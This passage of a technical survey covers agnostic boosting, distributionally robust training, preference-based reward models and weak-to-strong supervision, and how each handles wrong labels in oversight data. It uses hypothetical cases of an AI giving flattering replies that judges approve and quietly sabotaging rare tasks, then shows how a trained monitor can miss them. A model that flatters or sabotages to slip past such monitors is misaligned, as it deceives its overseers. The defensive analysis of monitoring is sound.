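The weak learner is now judged by its correlation, which is its accuracy minus its error. A coin flip has a correlation of zero and a perfect rule has a correlation of 1. The weak learner must reach at least γ times the correlation of the best reference rule, minus a small allowance. If the best rule has an error of 20 percent, its correlation is 0.6. With γ = 0.2 and an allowance of 0.02, the weak learner needs a correlation of 0.1, which is an error of 45 percent. If the opponent shifts the weight until even the best rule has an error of 45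 percent, the required correlation falls to zero, which a coin flip meets. The opponent therefore can't break the weak-learning assumption by concentrating on cases that nobody could get right.

*Online Agnostic Boosting via Regret Minimization* (Brukhim, Chen and colleagues, 2020) also treats the problem as a zero-sum game, but its opponent changes the labels of cases, whereas AdaBoost's opponent changes their weights. Every case keeps its original share of the training data. The opponent assigns each case a number *p* between −1 and 1, and the weak learner sees the given label with probability (1 + *p*)/2 and the opposite label otherwise. At *p* = 1 the learner always sees the given label, and at *p* = 0 the label is random, so the learner learns nothing from it. The opponent can therefore remove the influence of cases that the rules already handle, but it cannot make a mislabelled case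 more common.

Boosting takes more data when we make no assumptions about the labelling errors. *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting* (da Cunha, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for this case, and a lower bound from the same line of work shows that no algorithm can succeed with much less data. The table gives rough sample sizes for γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, omitting constants, logarithms and the factor for the complexity of the rules.

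| Method | Samples grow as | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard boosting, perfect labels | 1/(γ²ε) | 10 thousand |
| Kalai and Kanade (2009) | 1/(γ⁴ε⁴) | 1 trillion |
| Ghai and Singh (2024) | 1/(γ³ε³) | 1 billion |
| da Cunha and colleagues (2025) | 1/(γ²ε²) | 1 million |

The 2025 algorithm is impractical because it runs boosting on every possible relabelling of the training set, and 1,000 cases have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ relabellings. In *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time*, da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Paudice (2026) reduced the running time to a power of the number of cases, but the power is still large. If the weak learner needs 50 cases per call, the bound on the number of calls grows as the 53rd power of the size of the training set. When the labels are nearly perfect, so that the best reference rule has an error no larger than about ε, the required sample size falls to roughly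 that of standard boosting.

Agnostic boosting measures errors against the labels it receives, which is its main limitation for an overseer. Suppose human judges wrongly approve every flattering reply, and such replies make up 10 percent of the cases. The rule that best fits the labels will also approve flattery, so a classifier that matches this rule meets the guarantee but is wrong on all of those cases.

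### Worst-case training

Developers of neural networks rarely run boosting, but many use distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which solves a similar minimax problem. DRO trains a model to minimise its average loss on the worst distribution of cases an opponent can choose within some distance of the training data. One common version minimises the average loss on the worst fraction α of the cases. This is the same as letting the opponent choose any weighting that gives no case more than 1/(α*n*), so the opponent has the same options as in smooth boosting with κ = α.

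DRO is meant to protect small groups that ordinary training would neglect. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found in *DORO* that on real data DRO often did worse than ordinary training, and that its accuracy fluctuated from one pass to the next. They used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, to trace both problems to outliers. They trained an ordinary model, removed the 200 cases with the highest loss, and repeated this until 1,000 of the 5,049 training cases were gone. On the remaining cases, DRO became stable and accurate. They then flipped 20 percent of the remaining labels. Ordinary training hardly suffered, but DRO became inaccurate and unstable again.

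The cap explains the result because, if 20 percent of the labels are wrong and α is 20 percent or less, the worst portion can consist entirely of mislabelled examples.

Their remedy, which gives the paper its name, discards the fraction ε of cases with the highest loss before applying DRO to the rest. In a batch of 1,000 cases with ε = 2 percent and α = 10 percent, it drops the 20 worst cases and trains on the next 98. The fraction ε must be at least the true rate of bad data, which the developer usually has to guess. If ε is too large, real failures are among the first cases discarded. A kind of failure that makes up one percent of the data and always has a high loss would disappear from that batch. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that the remedy's theoretical guarantee requires unusually strong assumptions, because it limits how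 extreme the model's losses can be, whereas standard robust statistics would limit only the data.

Knowing which group each case belongs to may not solve the problem. Group DRO gives extra weight to the group with the highest average loss, so that single odd cases matter less. But *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies suggesting that wrong labels can severely damage many methods for protecting small groups, especially those that rely on losses, whether or not the developer knows the groups. One of its examples is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which most water birds appear over water and most land birds over land, so a model that relies on the background does badly on the exceptions.

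Jo and colleagues weight training cases by their resemblance to trusted examples instead of by their loss. They use a small validation set with trustworthy labels and group memberships to build a reference mixture that favours the neglected groups, and give more weight to training cases that are closer to it. A land bird mislabelled as a water bird does not look like the trusted examples of water birds, so it gets little weight however high its loss is. Jo and colleagues report that the method still works when the wrong labels are concentrated in the small groups, whereas an earlier method that corrects labels from neighbouring cases fails. Wrong labels in oversight data are probably concentrated in the same way, because people make more mistakes on rare and difficult cases.

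*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also uses a trusted set to guide the weights. The method's accuracy on the worst group fell only slightly when 40 percent of the labels in the larger, reweighted set were wrong. The paper advises developers with a limited budget to spend it on the quality of the trusted set. Both methods therefore depend on correct labels in the trusted set, which can only represent kinds of failure that its makers knew to include.

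So far, theory offers little help for realistic models. Cao and Li (2026) prove in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* that an efficient algorithm can come within a constant factor of the best worst-group loss when the labels contain arbitrary errors, but their theorem covers only a single neuron.

### Human preference data

Most reward models are trained on pairs of replies, each labelled with a person's judgement of which reply is better. Training usually minimises ln(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), where *z* is the preferred reply's score minus the other's. Up to scale, this is LogitBoost's cost function, so it belongs to the class in Long and Servedio's theorem. The connection between reward models and the theorem is an inference, and the theorem would apply directly only to a reward model that adds up a few fixed features.

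Giving difficult comparisons extra weight removes the limit that the logistic loss places on each comparison's influence. Under the logistic loss alone, a comparison's influence on the scores is 1/(1 + *e*^*z*), which is 0.5 when the model is undecided and never exceeds 1. A badly missed comparison therefore has at most twice the influence of an undecided one, while under AdaBoost's exponential loss it could have thousands of times as much.

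People also disagree about preferences, which makes the minority's judgements look like hard cases. Suppose 75 percent of people prefer reply A to reply B, and the training data contains many such comparisons, each labelled by one person. Ordinary training settles at *z* = ln 3, or about 1.1, in favour of A. This corresponds to a 75 percent chance that a person prefers A, which matches the population.

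Now suppose the developer trains on the worst 25 percent of the comparisons. As long as the model favours A, the person chose B in every one of these comparisons, so training lowers A's score. The reverse happens if the model comes to favour B. Training can therefore only stop at *z* = 0, where the model has no preference, even though people prefer A three to one and none of the labels are careless. The same happens for any worst portion up to half of the data, because choices of B then make up at least half of that portion when the model favours A.

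This may be the right outcome if the 25 percent minority is a group whose interests the majority ignores, but it is the wrong one if they misread the replies. A developer cannot tell which happened from the labels alone, and would need to know who gave each label or ask the same people again.

### Weak learners and weak supervisors

Weak-to-strong generalisation is easy to confuse with boosting because the two fields use similar terms, and both study how to get good results from poor components. In a typical weak-to-strong experiment, a capable student model learns only from the labels of a less capable supervisor, and often becomes more accurate than the supervisor. The experiment models a future in which people supervise systems that know more than they do.

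In boosting, the weak learner receives correct labels and returns a poor rule, whereas a weak supervisor supplies poor labels to a capable student. The weak learner also needs an edge on every weighting of the cases, while researchers usually describe a supervisor by its average accuracy. A supervisor that is right 70 percent of the time may always be wrong on the same 30 percent of cases, and it has no edge when the weighting is concentrated on them.

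The student improves on the supervisor by failing to copy some of its mistakes. Reweighting for difficulty would work against this. A booster would count every disagreement with the supervisor as an error, even where the student is right, and would raise the weight of those cases until the student learned the supervisor's wrong labels.

Boosting can still help one step earlier, by improving the supervisor. EnsemW2S, which Aakriti Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines several weak language models using a procedure modelled on AdaBoost. The combined model then labels data for a stronger student. The method applies the reweighting to cases with correct labels, but it assumes that the models' relative accuracy on those cases carries over to the harder ones the student learns from.

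Accuracy may also be the wrong basis for choosing supervisors. Li and Cai argue that only the errors a student can represent should affect how much a supervisor counts, because those are the only errors the student inherits.

Suppose supervisor 1 has a squared error of 1, all of which the student would inherit. Supervisor 2 has a squared error of 10, but the student would inherit an error of only 0.1 from it. The two supervisors' errors are unrelated. The usual method weights each supervisor by the inverse of its total error, which gives supervisor 1 about 91 percent of the weight, and the student inherits an error of 0.83. Weighting by the inverse of the inherited error gives supervisor 2 that weight instead, and the student inherits an error of 0.09. Li and Cai prove that, for students that learn linearly, the ratio between the two inherited errors can be arbitrarily large.

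Developers cannot find the best weights from unlabelled data alone. In one of Li and Cai's constructions, there are two possible worlds, and two supervisors each give the same labels in both. The best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in one world and the reverse in the other. Training on supervisor 1 makes the student worse than its supervisor in the first world and better in the second. A few correct labels can be enough to find the best weights, because with *m* supervisors at most *m* − 1 quantities are unknown, however large the student is.

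### Rare failures that look like bad labels

Capping weights, discarding a fraction of the cases and widening the group all reduce the influence of isolated high-loss cases, whether those are labelling mistakes or rare, real failures. Suppose a developer has 10,000 oversight cases, of which 100 have wrong labels and 20 show a real failure, such as a model that quietly sabotages one task in 500. Smooth boosting then gives the developer these options.

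| κ | Most weight on the 100 wrong labels | Most weight on the 20 real failures | Errors the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 1% | 2,000 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 4% | 500 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 20% | 100 |
| 0.002 | 100% | 100% | 20 |

If the weak learner must reach an edge of 0.1, its rule can be wrong on 40 percent of the weight. The 20 failures can therefore force it to respond only if they hold more than 40 percent, which requires κ to be below 0.005. But the wrong labels can already take all of the weight when κ is 0.01. When κ is 0.2, the wrong labels do little damage, but the final vote can miss every act of sabotage and still be well within its guarantee.

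No value of κ separates the two groups, because the cap depends only on the number of cases. The developer needs information from outside the training loss. The easiest source is often a second review of the heaviest cases, since boosting gives the suspicious ones the most weight. If the 120 cases in this example have the largest weights, a reviewer can correct the bad labels by checking 120 cases instead of 10,000, and the developer can then remove the cap for the real failures. This works only if the reviewer does not share the first judge's mistakes. Otherwise the reviewer will confirm the wrong labels, and the developer will remove the cap for those cases too.
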